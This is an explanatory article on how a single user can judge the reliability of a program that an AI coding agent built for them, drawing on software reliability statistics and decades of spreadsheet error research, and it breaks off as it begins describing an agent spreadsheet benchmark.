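# Checking software that an AI agent built for one person

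## Programs that agents make for one person

A single-user program is made for one person's need, and nobody else runs it. Such programs are as old as the personal computer, and most have been spreadsheets or short scripts. People can now also get them from an agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code by itself in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the best-known agents. A person who has never programmed can describe a tool to either one and be using it within hours.

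That person then depends on a program whose code they have probably not read and whose mistakes nobody else will run into. A good deal of evidence bears on how they can check whether the program is right, and much of it comes from decades of research on spreadsheets.

### From a request to a program

Many AI agents can act only through tools that a developer has prepared for them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent with four tools, for reading a balance, withdrawing, depositing and transferring. The developer builds guardrails into each tool to stop forbidden transactions and wrong calculations. A coding agent writes its own programs instead. It looks around the folder or system it is working in, writes a script, runs it, and uses the error messages to correct it before running it again. If it needs a capability that the computer lacks, it installs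 a package of ready-made code. This makes it far more versatile than the banking agent, but its programs don't have the developer's guardrails, so a new program checks for a wrong sum only if the agent writes that check.

In this constructed example, a freelance translator asks an agent for an invoicing program and runs it once a week. The request specifies a fee of 0.12 per word, a minimum fee of 40, and a 25% extra charge for rush jobs. An invoice for 1,000 words should therefore come to 120 for ordinary work and 150 for rush work. An agent given such a request typically looks through the files it has access to, chooses a programming language, writes the code, tries it out, fixes what breaks, and finishes with a short message describing the result.

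Users leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges. Each user message led to around ten actions on average (reading files, editing code, running commands), and in about 2% of sessions the average was above a hundred. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which files to change. The translator, for example, supplies the rates, but the agent probably decides what the program does when a word count is missing, and the translator may never learn that there was a decision to make.

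Most of the work also tends to come early. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and university economists, used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced human. Users were more than twice as likely to request over an hour's work in the first message of a conversation as in the fourth. So a user often gets a more or less complete program at the start, and then asks for small changes to it.

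### How a private program differs from other software

The buyer of a commercial product pays a vendor to handle most of what can go wrong. The vendor spreads the cost of development over many customers and supplies updates and support. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the costs of buying and building software. The costs of buying are the price, integration with the customer's other systems, administration and lock-in. The costs of building are implementation, verification, moving the old data over, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. The paper is mainly about organisations, but the list fits the translator well enough. Verification appears only among the costs of building. More capable agents clearly make implementation cheaper, but the paper leaves open whether they also make verification, maintenance and failure cheaper.

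Anyone may inspect the code of an open-source project, and a maintainer usually reviews a change before accepting it. In *The age of personalized software*, the programmer Saffron describes an agent-written change that never went through this review. Saffron disliked the screen-sharing dialog of Hyprland, a desktop environment for Linux. Somebody had asked for an improvement in 2022, but the project depends mostly on one maintainer, who had not got to it. Saffron used agents to build a better dialog in about an hour, then decided not to offer it to the project. Saffron knew little about the language and libraries involved, and thought it wrong to make the maintainer spend hours reviewing machine-written code. The new dialog works for Saffron, but it remains in a private copy, which Saffron calls "software for one", and nobody else has looked at it.

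A tool that colleagues share in an office falls somewhere between a program for one person and a commercial product. It may have no formal review, but several people see its output, and someone has to understand it when its author leaves. In *An experiment in vibe coding*, Lawson, a professional web developer, describes building a travel planner for one person, his wife, in about five hours without editing any code by hand. He would not work that way in his day job, where teammates need to understand the code and customers pay for it.

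The line between software for one person and software for a few is not sharp. *Software for One* (Waxman, 2026) lists several personal apps. One adjusts the size of a smoothie to that morning's run, and only Waxman is likely to notice if the size is wrong. Another turns a sleep consultant's plan for a child into a schedule that Waxman, his wife and their nanny all look at every day, so any of them could notice a nap in the wrong place.

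### Who builds them, and for what

Nobody has counted programs with exactly one user. The available data on who uses agents and what they ask for include these programs but don't separate them from the rest.

Johnston and colleagues found that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) put the number above 5 million at the start of June. In August, an article in the Chinese technology press, Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), reported 20 million. Part of that increase may come from a broader count, since the milestones OpenAI announced in July combined Codex with another product, ChatGPT Work. Even so, only a minority of people used agents at midyear. Among those who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used Codex,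 compared with 17.3% in organisations.

Most of these users are software developers, but the number of other users is growing faster. Johnston and colleagues had a classifier label each request, then gave each user the label that came up most often over 30 days. Their rounded figures for personal accounts add up to about 59% who were developers of some kind and about 8% who used Codex mainly for private purposes (hobbies, learning, personal finance, entertainment, running a household). Most of the rest did other kinds of professional or academic work. OpenAI estimates that such knowledge workers make up about 20% of all Codex users, and 46% of them have Codex write code in a given week. Claude Code's users have a similar range of occupations. Where Anthropic could infer an occupation, the largest groups after software were business and finance, the arts and media, management, and the sciences.

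None of these labels identifies programs with one user. The translator's invoicing program would count as work, a developer's private script would count as software development, and a question about a tax form would count as personal finance even though it produces no program. Anthropic also could not see whether people kept using the code from a session or threw it away. The June edition of the company's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers broader usage, but it does not show whether private programs are common or rare either. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, and the personal share of all conversations in those products rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

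In first-hand accounts, people often build a program because an existing product has disappeared or never quite suited them. In *Vibe coding, one year later*, Scheinfeldt (2026) describes logging swimming workouts for years in an app whose developers were withdrawing the version for individuals. No other app could turn typed notes into totals, so Scheinfeldt built a replacement with Claude. OpenAI describes Luke Xing, who has hearing loss in one ear and made a desktop app that tests his hearing at different frequencies and rebalances the sound. It also describes Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor whose scripts update his course pages and, by his estimate, save him four to five hours a week. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026) is about blind and low-vision people who use agents to make their own assistive tools.

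These are mostly success stories, some of them chosen by the company that sells the agent, so they are weak evidence that the programs work. Lawson reports that his wife, who knew some HTML and CSS, first tried to build the travel planner herself with another tool but gave up when it kept repeating its errors. In Anthropic's sessions, though, people outside software succeeded nearly as often as software professionals. Organisations are also building software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses in which 32% reported skipping at least one software purchase because their organisation could build the function with agents. They add that such answers do not establish how reliable the resulting tools are.

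### Faults, failures and silent failures

A fault is a mistake in a program, whether or not it has ever had an effect. A failure happens when a fault makes the program do the wrong thing. Suppose the agent left the 25% rush surcharge out of the translator's program. The fault is there from the first day, but in a week without rush jobs every invoice is correct. The program fails when a rush job of 1,000 words comes in and it bills 120 instead of 150.

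It is also a silent failure, meaning the user does not notice it because the result is plausible, as an invoice for 120 is. Saffron's new dialog, by contrast, crashed for a time whenever it closed. The agent had introduced that fault too, but a crash is hard to miss, and Saffron tracked it down with the agent's help. Lawson likewise noticed that typing in the travel planner was slow. Users' accounts only include failures that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to how common silent failures are.

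Many people build these programs by "vibe coding": they prompt an AI, judge the result mainly by running it, and prompt again when something looks wrong. Judging programs this way makes silent failures more likely to last. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who work this way, in equal groups of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups were broadly aware that AI-written code has weaknesses. About 45% of the professionals reported always checking the code before use, while the non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking it. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, but the paper also cites earlier studies in which users took the fact that code runs as a sign that it is correct, a test the translator's program would pass every week despite leaving out the surcharge.

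### The spreadsheet as precedent

The translator is doing what researchers call end-user programming, which is programming by people who want the result for their own work and are not professional developers. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023) describes it as being both the programmer and the user of the program. It was widespread long before agents. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) cites an estimate of more than 55 million end-user programmers in the United States by 2012, and points out that they need to test, debug and secure their programs much as professionals do. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) notes that much of the research on them concerns spreadsheets.

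Spreadsheets closely resemble programs that agents make for one person, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence. The person who builds a spreadsheet is usually the person who relies on it, and few authors test theirs systematically. Some spreadsheets circulate through whole companies, but a great many are used by only one person. A wrong formula normally still shows a number, so failures tend to give no warning. Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence* likens the arrival of Claude Code to that of Excel in 1985. Since the 1980s researchers have counted the errors in spreadsheets and tested how well people find them, but no comparable research exists yet for these agent-made programs.

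The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, someone who types a formula knows roughly what it should do and can usually recognise it later, but the translator typed only three pricing rules and the agent wrote everything else. The agent may have misunderstood the request and written a program that does something other than what the user meant, a kind of error that hardly arises when the author and the user are the same person. Second, a spreadsheet shows its intermediate results in its cells, while a program may show only the final invoice. An agent may make fewer mistakes of other kinds, though, because it can run and repair its code many times and is less likely than a tired person to select one row too few. So the spreadsheet figures could be too low or too high for agents' programs.

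The other, more serious weakness is that we can learn a good deal about wrong numbers from studies of spreadsheets, but very little about wrong actions. A spreadsheet mostly calculates, and somebody reads the number before anything happens. Spreadsheets can contain macros that do more, but the research is mainly about formulas. An agent's program can act directly on files, accounts and devices. *How I built my own personal AI agent* (Lambert, 2026) describes an assistant, built in three weeks with Claude Code, that can access its owner's notes, data tables and part of his file storage, and that monitors his home servers. Inoue's scripts change assignments and post announcements that his students see. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, ordinary users began at the start of 2026 to let agents themselves manage calendars, read and write files, control browsers and run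 scripts. If the translator's program only prepares invoices, the translator can check each one before it goes out. If it also emails them to clients, a wrong invoice goes out before anyone can notice it.

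## What many users find that one user cannot

Only the translator will run the invoicing program, so the translator has to find its faults alone. A buyer of commercial accounting software benefits from thousands of other users who have already run the same code on their own invoices. Some of them have reported problems, and the vendor has sent the fixes to everyone. How much a single user loses without them can largely be calculated, and researchers who study software for aircraft and nuclear plants worked out most of the arithmetic decades ago.

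### How a user base finds faults

A fault causes a failure only when someone gives the program an input that reaches the faulty code. Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), a post on a blog about software data, even says that users cause faults, since they choose which functions run and on what input. Ten thousand people who each run a program once a week run it more times in that week than one of them would in 190 years. They also use it differently. Some bill in yen or have a client without a postal address, so they run code that the translator's work never reaches.

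When one user hits a failure, other users benefit only if someone who can repair the program hears about it. Microsoft automated this reporting for Windows. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that collected error reports from about a billion machines and sorted them into groups. Developers used the groups to decide what to work on first and to tell users about fixes. A user could therefore get a fix for an error that only other people had encountered.

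Debian, a large collection of free software, relies on people to write its bug reports. According to *Perspectives on Bugs in the Debian Bug Tracking System*, most reports come from people who appear in the database only once, although a few people have filed more than 1,000 each. Collecting reports this way takes many users. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011) found that a Debian package's popularity limits the number of defects people report in it, so a short list of known bugs may only mean that few people use the package. The translator's program has one user, so its list will be very short even if the program is bad.

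Even a huge user base needs time to find faults. Shape of Code analysed 53 releases of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and found that on average 58% of post-release fixes came more than 200 days after the release.

### Faults that strike once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Ed Adams of IBM published the best-known data on how rarely some faults cause failures. He had gone through several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, sort the faults in his data into eight classes by how long a product runs, on average, before a given fault causes a failure.

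| Average running time per failure, for one fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running, and this share was nearly the same in all nine products (31% to 34%). IBM could learn of such faults only because it had so many customers. Across 10,000 installations, a fault of this kind causes a failure about twice a year.

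The last column is better news for a single user, because the two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user sees. The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. Somebody who installs an established product therefore benefits mainly because other people have already run into the few frequent faults. The translator has to run into those faults first-hand, and the rare ones make up most of what is left only after that.

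IBM's products were large systems that people wrote by hand, so these percentages may not hold for a short script from an agent. There is some evidence that agents' programs also have faults that rarely cause failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, a task that researchers first used for a similar experiment in the 1980s. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 random tests and ran each on a million more random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed, two failed fewer than 100 times, 18 failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1% of the time.

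Two hundred tests correspond to almost four years of weekly use. After 200 tests without a failure, 21 of the 48 programs still had faults. Most of those 21 would each fail roughly once in 19 to 190 years if somebody ran them weekly on inputs like these.

### What a clean record proves

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how likely a program is to run for a further time t without failing, if the observer knows only that it has already run for a time t0 without failing.

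They assume that failures come at random, at an average rate that is constant but unknown. Before the program has run at all, the observer treats every possible rate as equally plausible. The clean period then counts against the high rates, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed by now. To be exact, a program that fails at rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt0) of getting through the period t0, so the observer gives each rate a weight in proportion to that chance. For each rate there is also a chance, e^(−λt), of getting through the further time t. Averaging that chance over all the rates, with their weights, gives

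t0 / (t0 + t).

When t equals t0, this probability is one half. After a clean year, the translator has an even chance of a second clean year, a one-in-six chance of five more, and a one-in-eleven chance of ten more.

This is probably too gloomy, since hardly anyone would think a rate of a thousand failures a day as plausible as one a year. Littlewood and Strigini call the starting assumption rather unrealistic. They adopted it because a more common way to express ignorance gives no usable forecast when there have been no failures. They also considered observers who have prior beliefs. In one example, an observer who sees 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they put that chance at nearly 46% beforehand. The 1,000 hours raise it by only about four percentage points.

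A simpler rule needs no prior beliefs. If a program fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than about 3/n of its runs, because a program that fails more often would have failed by then at least 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) reproduces the corresponding table from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The table requires 300 clean runs to show a failure rate below one in 100, and 3,000 to show a rate below one in 1,000.

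The programs in the trial by Ron and colleagues fit the rule. A program that passes 200 tests should have a failure rate of at most 1.5%, and the worst program's rate was about 1%. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### The numbers for weekly use

The translator runs the program 52 times a year. After a year without failures, the translator can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 6%, which could still mean three wrong invoices every year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 58 years without a failure.

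A fault that occurs once in 5,000 runs is much more frequent than Adams's 5,000-year faults. Even so, the translator, who runs the program weekly, would encounter it after about 96 years on average. If 10,000 people ran the program weekly, one of them would encounter it about twice a week.

The translator could safely ignore one such fault, but a program may have many. A hundred of them together make about 2% of runs fail, so the translator has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure within the year. After a failure, the agent can repair the fault responsible, but the other 99 remain and the failure rate only drops from 2% to 1.98%. The 10,000 users would encounter almost all of the hundred faults within a month.

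Real debugging shows the same slow progress. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers tried to repair the cause of every failure during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

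Repairs can also do harm. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from an earlier attempt to fix something else. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time. This matters for agents' programs because users tend to ask for a series of small changes after the first version. If the translator has something changed every three months, no version gets more than about 13 clean runs, which bound the failure rate only at about 21%. Earlier runs still provide some evidence if the change was small and affected nothing else, but someone who doesn't read the code can't easily check that.

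A computer can do 3,000 runs in minutes. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. But somebody still has to know the right result for each test, and the confidence a long test gives depends on whether those results are correct. Ron and colleagues could run a million inputs because they had a reference program to compare with, which they had checked with 82 tests of its own. The translator has only three pricing rules and a calculator for working out the right results.

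### Narrow use and unnoticed failures

The arithmetic so far treats all users as alike, which may make the single user's position look worse than it is. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose one customer in a hundred bills in yen, and a fault makes one in 50 of their invoices wrong. The fault then occurs once in 5,000 runs across the whole user base, but a translator who bills only in euros will never see it. Many of the faults that a large user base uncovers would never have affected most of the people who receive the fix.

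The 3/n rule also gives the single user an advantage, because it holds for any mix of inputs as long as the mix stays the same. Ladkin makes this point in reply to an expert who believed that all inputs must be equally likely. So the translator's 52 clean invoices are evidence about exactly the kind of invoice the translator sends, unlike 52 clean runs by a stranger.

But this argument is weaker for a private program than for a commercial one. Commercial software has many functions that a given customer never uses, and faults in those functions can't hurt that customer. The translator's program probably contains little that the translator didn't ask for, so the translator may encounter a larger share of its faults.

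The mix of inputs also changes. A translator who has had no rush jobs for a year has no evidence about how the software handles them, and the next job may be one. Shape of Code looked at a program from the trial by Ron and colleagues that failed about once in 2,400 inputs overall. A model with two kinds of input fit the failures best, with about a tenth of the inputs failing once in 482 times and the rest once in 2,735. If someone's work shifted from the safer kind to the other, the failure rate would rise more than fivefold without any change in the program.

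Ladkin adds that every run must start from the same state. A program that only turns a word count into a price meets this condition, but one that also keeps a running invoice number or a total for the year carries data from each run to the next, so it may work 99 times and fail on the hundredth.

Silent failures weaken the single user's evidence most. The 3/n rule uses the number of runs without failure, but the translator can count only the runs in which nobody noticed a failure. Ladkin illustrates this with a blind person who draws balls from an urn and reports their colours at random. However many balls this person draws, the reports contain no information about the urn's contents.

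If the translator notices only half of the failures, a year with no noticed failures puts an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate, instead of 6%. If the translator notices one in ten, the bound is above 50%, and the year is almost no evidence that the program is reliable. Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be noticed than others. A client who is billed 150 instead of 120 may well complain, but one who gets a rush job at the ordinary price has no reason to. Unless the translator still works out some invoices by hand, the program can omit the rush surcharge for years without anyone noticing.

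Large user bases also miss silent failures, but if one careful person among 10,000 notices a wrong total and reports it, everyone gets the fix.

### The agent's record

Since the program has no other users, the translator might look at the agent's other programs. If the agent has made n programs for the translator and all of them worked, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one works at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The formula assumes that each program is an independent trial with the same chance of success, and that nothing else is known about this chance. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. The translator would need 98 successes in a row to reach 99%, and most private users will never ask for that many programs.

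Only programs similar to the new one should count, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, which controls an aircraft electronically, and if so, how similar. The translator might equally ask whether a script that counts words says anything about one that calculates fees. The maker may change as well, since a vendor can replace the model behind an agent from one month to the next. Different agents certainly don't share a record. In the trial by Ron and colleagues, all six programs from the agent Cursor passed the 200 tests, against eight of the 15 from Gemini. (By the formula, even six out of six only gives 7/8.)

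Success is also hard to define. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that nobody knows for certain that an earlier product had no faults. At best, people have examined it thoroughly and used it for a long time without trouble. For a private program, success often means only that its owner hasn't noticed anything wrong.

Still, a good reason to expect a program without faults would help a lot. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that if a program has a 50% chance of being fault-free from the start, one clean year raises the chance of a second, with equal use, to above 80%. This holds even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty version would fail. If the starting chance is 90%, the chance of a second clean year is above 95%. For someone who knows nothing in advance, the earlier formula puts it at only 50%.

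The trial by Ron and colleagues gives some support for a starting figure of 50% for an agent's program, since 27 of its 48 programs (56%) never failed in a million runs. But those agents had a detailed specification and 15 worked examples, and the trial had already excluded every program that failed any of 200 tests. A program built from a few sentences has had neither advantage, and the agent may have misread the request. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that statistics on large populations of small, similar programs could support claims of this kind, and agents now produce such populations every day. Thoroughly checking a sample of private programs would give single users a much better starting figure.

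### Widely used components

The translator can also benefit more directly from other people's experience by having the agent write as little new code as possible. An invoicing program has to handle dates, lay out a page and produce a PDF, and free packages that many other programs already use can do all of this. Littlewood and Strigini list reusing tried and trusted designs among the known good practices, because it helps both to make a system reliable and to show that it is. The translator shares these packages with other users, and gains from their bug reports as long as somebody installs the updates.

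The packages don't contain the translator's prices. If the agent leaves out the 25% surcharge, the invoice will be wrong even if every component works perfectly. The mistake would be in the few lines that join the components together, which nobody else has run. A package's record also reflects how most people use it, and an agent may use it differently.

Many free packages have hardly any users. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10.32 million of about 125 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. Someone who wants to benefit from other users has to ask the agent which packages it chose and how many people use them.

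Koren and colleagues also argue that agents are weakening the process that made popular packages reliable. An agent picks the packages, so the person using the program may not know which ones it contains, and doesn't read their documentation or report their bugs. Their paper is mainly an economic model in which maintainers' income depends on attention from users. In the model, as more people use packages only through agents, fewer maintainers find it worthwhile to share their work, and the average quality of what they share falls.

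The data behind this are suggestive. Downloads of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator reports that documentation visits have fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue has fallen close to 80%. A fall in visits doesn't prove a fall in bug reports, and agents could file reports themselves. But if Koren and colleagues are right, a package's download count increasingly overstates how many people would notice a failure and tell the maintainer. If the PDF package dropped the last line of an invoice, the translator would most likely ask the agent to work around it, and nobody else would hear of the problem.

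## Estimating the risk before any checking

Before spending an evening on checks, the translator needs a rough idea of how likely the invoicing program is to be wrong. A new program has no track record, and even a year of weekly use is little evidence that it works. But the translator can use a base rate, the share of similar programs that turned out to be wrong. Research on spreadsheets has produced many such figures. The figures for current agents are only months old, and many come from tasks much harder than a translator's invoices.

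### Errors per formula

The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that are wrong. Most figures come from experiments in which people build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known solution, so the researchers can find every error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) averages 14 of these studies, in which 967 people worked alone on a variety of tasks. On average, they got 3.9% of the cells wrong.

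Professional programmers do only slightly better at first. Panko lists four large collections of industry code inspections, about 10,000 inspections in total, with error rates between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines. But programmers then test their code before anybody relies on it, and few people test a spreadsheet in the same way. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites an estimate that errors remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines of code after several stages of testing.

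Experience helps less than people might expect. In one experiment that Panko describes, undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, business students with little spreadsheet experience got 2.1% wrong, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience got 1.1% wrong. The differences were not statistically significant, though the most experienced group had only 17 people. Panko reports that beginners in other fields typically make about twice as many errors as experienced people, so a similar difference with spreadsheets would fit that pattern.

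### From one formula to a whole spreadsheet

An error rate of 3.9% sounds tolerable, but a result usually depends on many formulas. If each formula has a chance p of being wrong, it has a chance 1 − p of being right. The chance that all n formulas behind a result are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Error rate per formula | 10 linked formulas | 25 linked formulas | 100 linked formulas |
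|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 33% | 63% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.39% | 4% | 9% | 32% |

The bottom row uses a tenth of the laboratory rate, which is slightly worse than the estimate for professional code after testing. Even at that rate, almost one in three results that depend on 100 formulas would be wrong.

This calculation assumes that every formula has the same chance of being wrong, that an error in one formula doesn't make errors in others more likely, and that any error makes the final result wrong. It also matters what n counts, because a formula that somebody writes once and copies down 500 rows is mostly one chance to go wrong, not 500. *Correctness is not enough* (2008), which uses the same calculation, describes a typical sample of spreadsheets with 3,000 to 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 different formulas. It warns that published error rates are hard to interpret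 because they may refer to all cells, to formula cells or to different formulas.

The laboratory results suggest that errors do not occur independently. In the experiments that Panko had collected by 2000, 51% of the spreadsheets contained an error, and most had 25 to 50 cells. At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, the calculation predicts that 63% to 86% of them would contain one. Part of the gap may arise because the two averages cover different sets of studies. But errors also cluster, because someone who misunderstands the problem gets several formulas wrong. This concentrates the errors in fewer spreadsheets than the average rate implies.

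If the translator had built the invoicing program as a spreadsheet with 25 formulas, 63% would be a reasonable first guess at the chance of a wrong result, though probably a little high.

### How far to trust the audits

Spreadsheets built in laboratory studies are exercises that nobody uses afterwards. For spreadsheets in real use, Panko combined six sets of intensive audits, most of them by commercial auditing firms that spent several days on each spreadsheet. The auditors found errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets.

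Error rates from spreadsheet audits depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditors look and what they count. Panko's list from 2000 covered 367 spreadsheets, and auditors found errors in only 24% of them. But 273 of the spreadsheets came from a British tax audit that recorded only errors large enough to raise the tax due, and it found such errors in 11% of those 273.

In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined an earlier version of Panko's collection, which covered 88 spreadsheets and reported errors in 94% of them and an average cell error rate of 5.2%. They found these numbers hard to rely on. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about what counted as an error. One firm's 30 audits made up 70% of the sample behind the 5.2%, with a rate of 6.9%. That rate was the share of formulas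 in first drafts about which the firm's auditors had raised "issues", which the firm had not reported as errors. The developers then revised these drafts six times on average.

Powell and his co-authors also doubt that laboratory error rates apply to real spreadsheets. In companies, a team may build a large spreadsheet over months and then use it repeatedly, while participants in an experiment work alone on a small one for a short time. This objection is weaker for a single-user program, which is often small, new and built in an afternoon.

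Powell, Baker and Lawson then carried out their own audit, which they describe in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008). They trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each and had them examine 50 spreadsheets in real use. The auditors ran two software tools to find suspicious cells and then read every formula they had not yet looked at. They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, affecting 1.79% of 270,722 formula cells.

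The largest category was numbers typed directly into formulas. This is bad practice because someone may later update the number in one place and not in another, but the result may be correct until then. Without that category, the rate falls to about 1%.

The true rate could also be higher. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including time to record and classify what they found, so they may have missed many errors. They also couldn't consult the people who had built the spreadsheets, and sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

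The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Most of the evidence is compatible with an error rate of 1% to 4% per formula. Even at 1%, a spreadsheet with 100 linked formulas is more likely than not to contain an error.

### Errors that change no result

Not every spreadsheet error changes a result that matters. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) measured the effect of errors in 25 spreadsheets, five from each of five organisations. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately, pooled their findings, and discussed every suspicious item with the spreadsheet's developer. They then corrected each confirmed error and recorded how much the most important affected result changed.

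The audits raised 381 issues, and the interviews confirmed 117 of them as errors, fewer than one in three. This is a good reason not to read the 6.9% from first drafts as an error rate. Of the 117 errors, 70 changed a result and 47 did not. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no confirmed errors, five had only errors that changed no result, and 11 had at least one error that changed a result.

64% of these spreadsheets contained an error, but only 44% gave a wrong number as a result. Of the 66 errors whose percentage effect the researchers could calculate, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error in dollar terms was $110,543,305. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports that field audits find "show stopper" errors in only about 5% of spreadsheets.

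The spreadsheets varied greatly in quality. Two of the 25 contained 66 of the 117 errors, while a small consulting firm supplied five that had none. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular author's work, and probably to a particular agent's.

Many of the 47 harmless errors could still cause failures later, because a formula referred to the wrong cell and that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Suppose the translator's program charges every client the first client's rate. Every invoice is correct as long as all clients pay 0.12 per word, but the program will bill the wrong amount when a client with a different rate arrives. An error like this may never cause a failure in a spreadsheet that somebody uses once, but the translator plans to use the program for years.

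### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

Panko divides errors that make a result wrong into three kinds. A logic error is a formula that uses the wrong method or expresses the right method incorrectly. A mechanical error is a slip, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. An omission error leaves out something that the result needs. In the translator's program, charging the minimum fee per page instead of per job would be a logic error, a rate of 0.21 instead of 0.12 would be a mechanical error, and a missing rush surcharge would be an omission error.

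The shares of logic errors, mechanical errors and omissions vary with the task. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical errors and 31% were omissions. In another, the shares were 44%, 3% and 53%. Panko attributes the many omissions to the wording of the second problem. Participants had to estimate the cost of two walls, each of which would take a crew of two three eight-hour days to build. Many left out the number of workers, the days or the hours. A user's request to an agent may be just as dense, although an agent is less likely to miss a number it contains.

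The auditors of the 50 spreadsheets found few omissions. They recorded 483 errors, counting an error copied into many cells as one. Of these, 182 were numbers typed into formulas. Of the other 301, 53% were references to the wrong cell, 35% were logic errors, 6% were copying errors, 4% were omissions and 2% were wrong input data.

People at work may leave things out more often than audits show, because an auditor who sees only the finished spreadsheet can notice a formula that points to an empty cell, but not a cost that the author forgot altogether. People who check spreadsheets are generally worst at finding omissions. The translator has an advantage over those auditors because the translator knows what the invoice should contain.

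### What agents get wrong

The closest direct evidence on agents' error rates comes from MBABench-2.0, a test of whether agents can build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues published it in October 2026 in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*.

Finance experts wrote 101 tasks, ranging from personal-finance calculators to company valuations. They estimated that the hardest would take 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years of experience. In each task, the agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions, any data it needs and questions, and has to build a financial model to answer them. The test covered more than 20 agents, which combined eight AI models with up to four kinds of software for running them, such as Codex or an Excel add-in. Each agent tried each task once.

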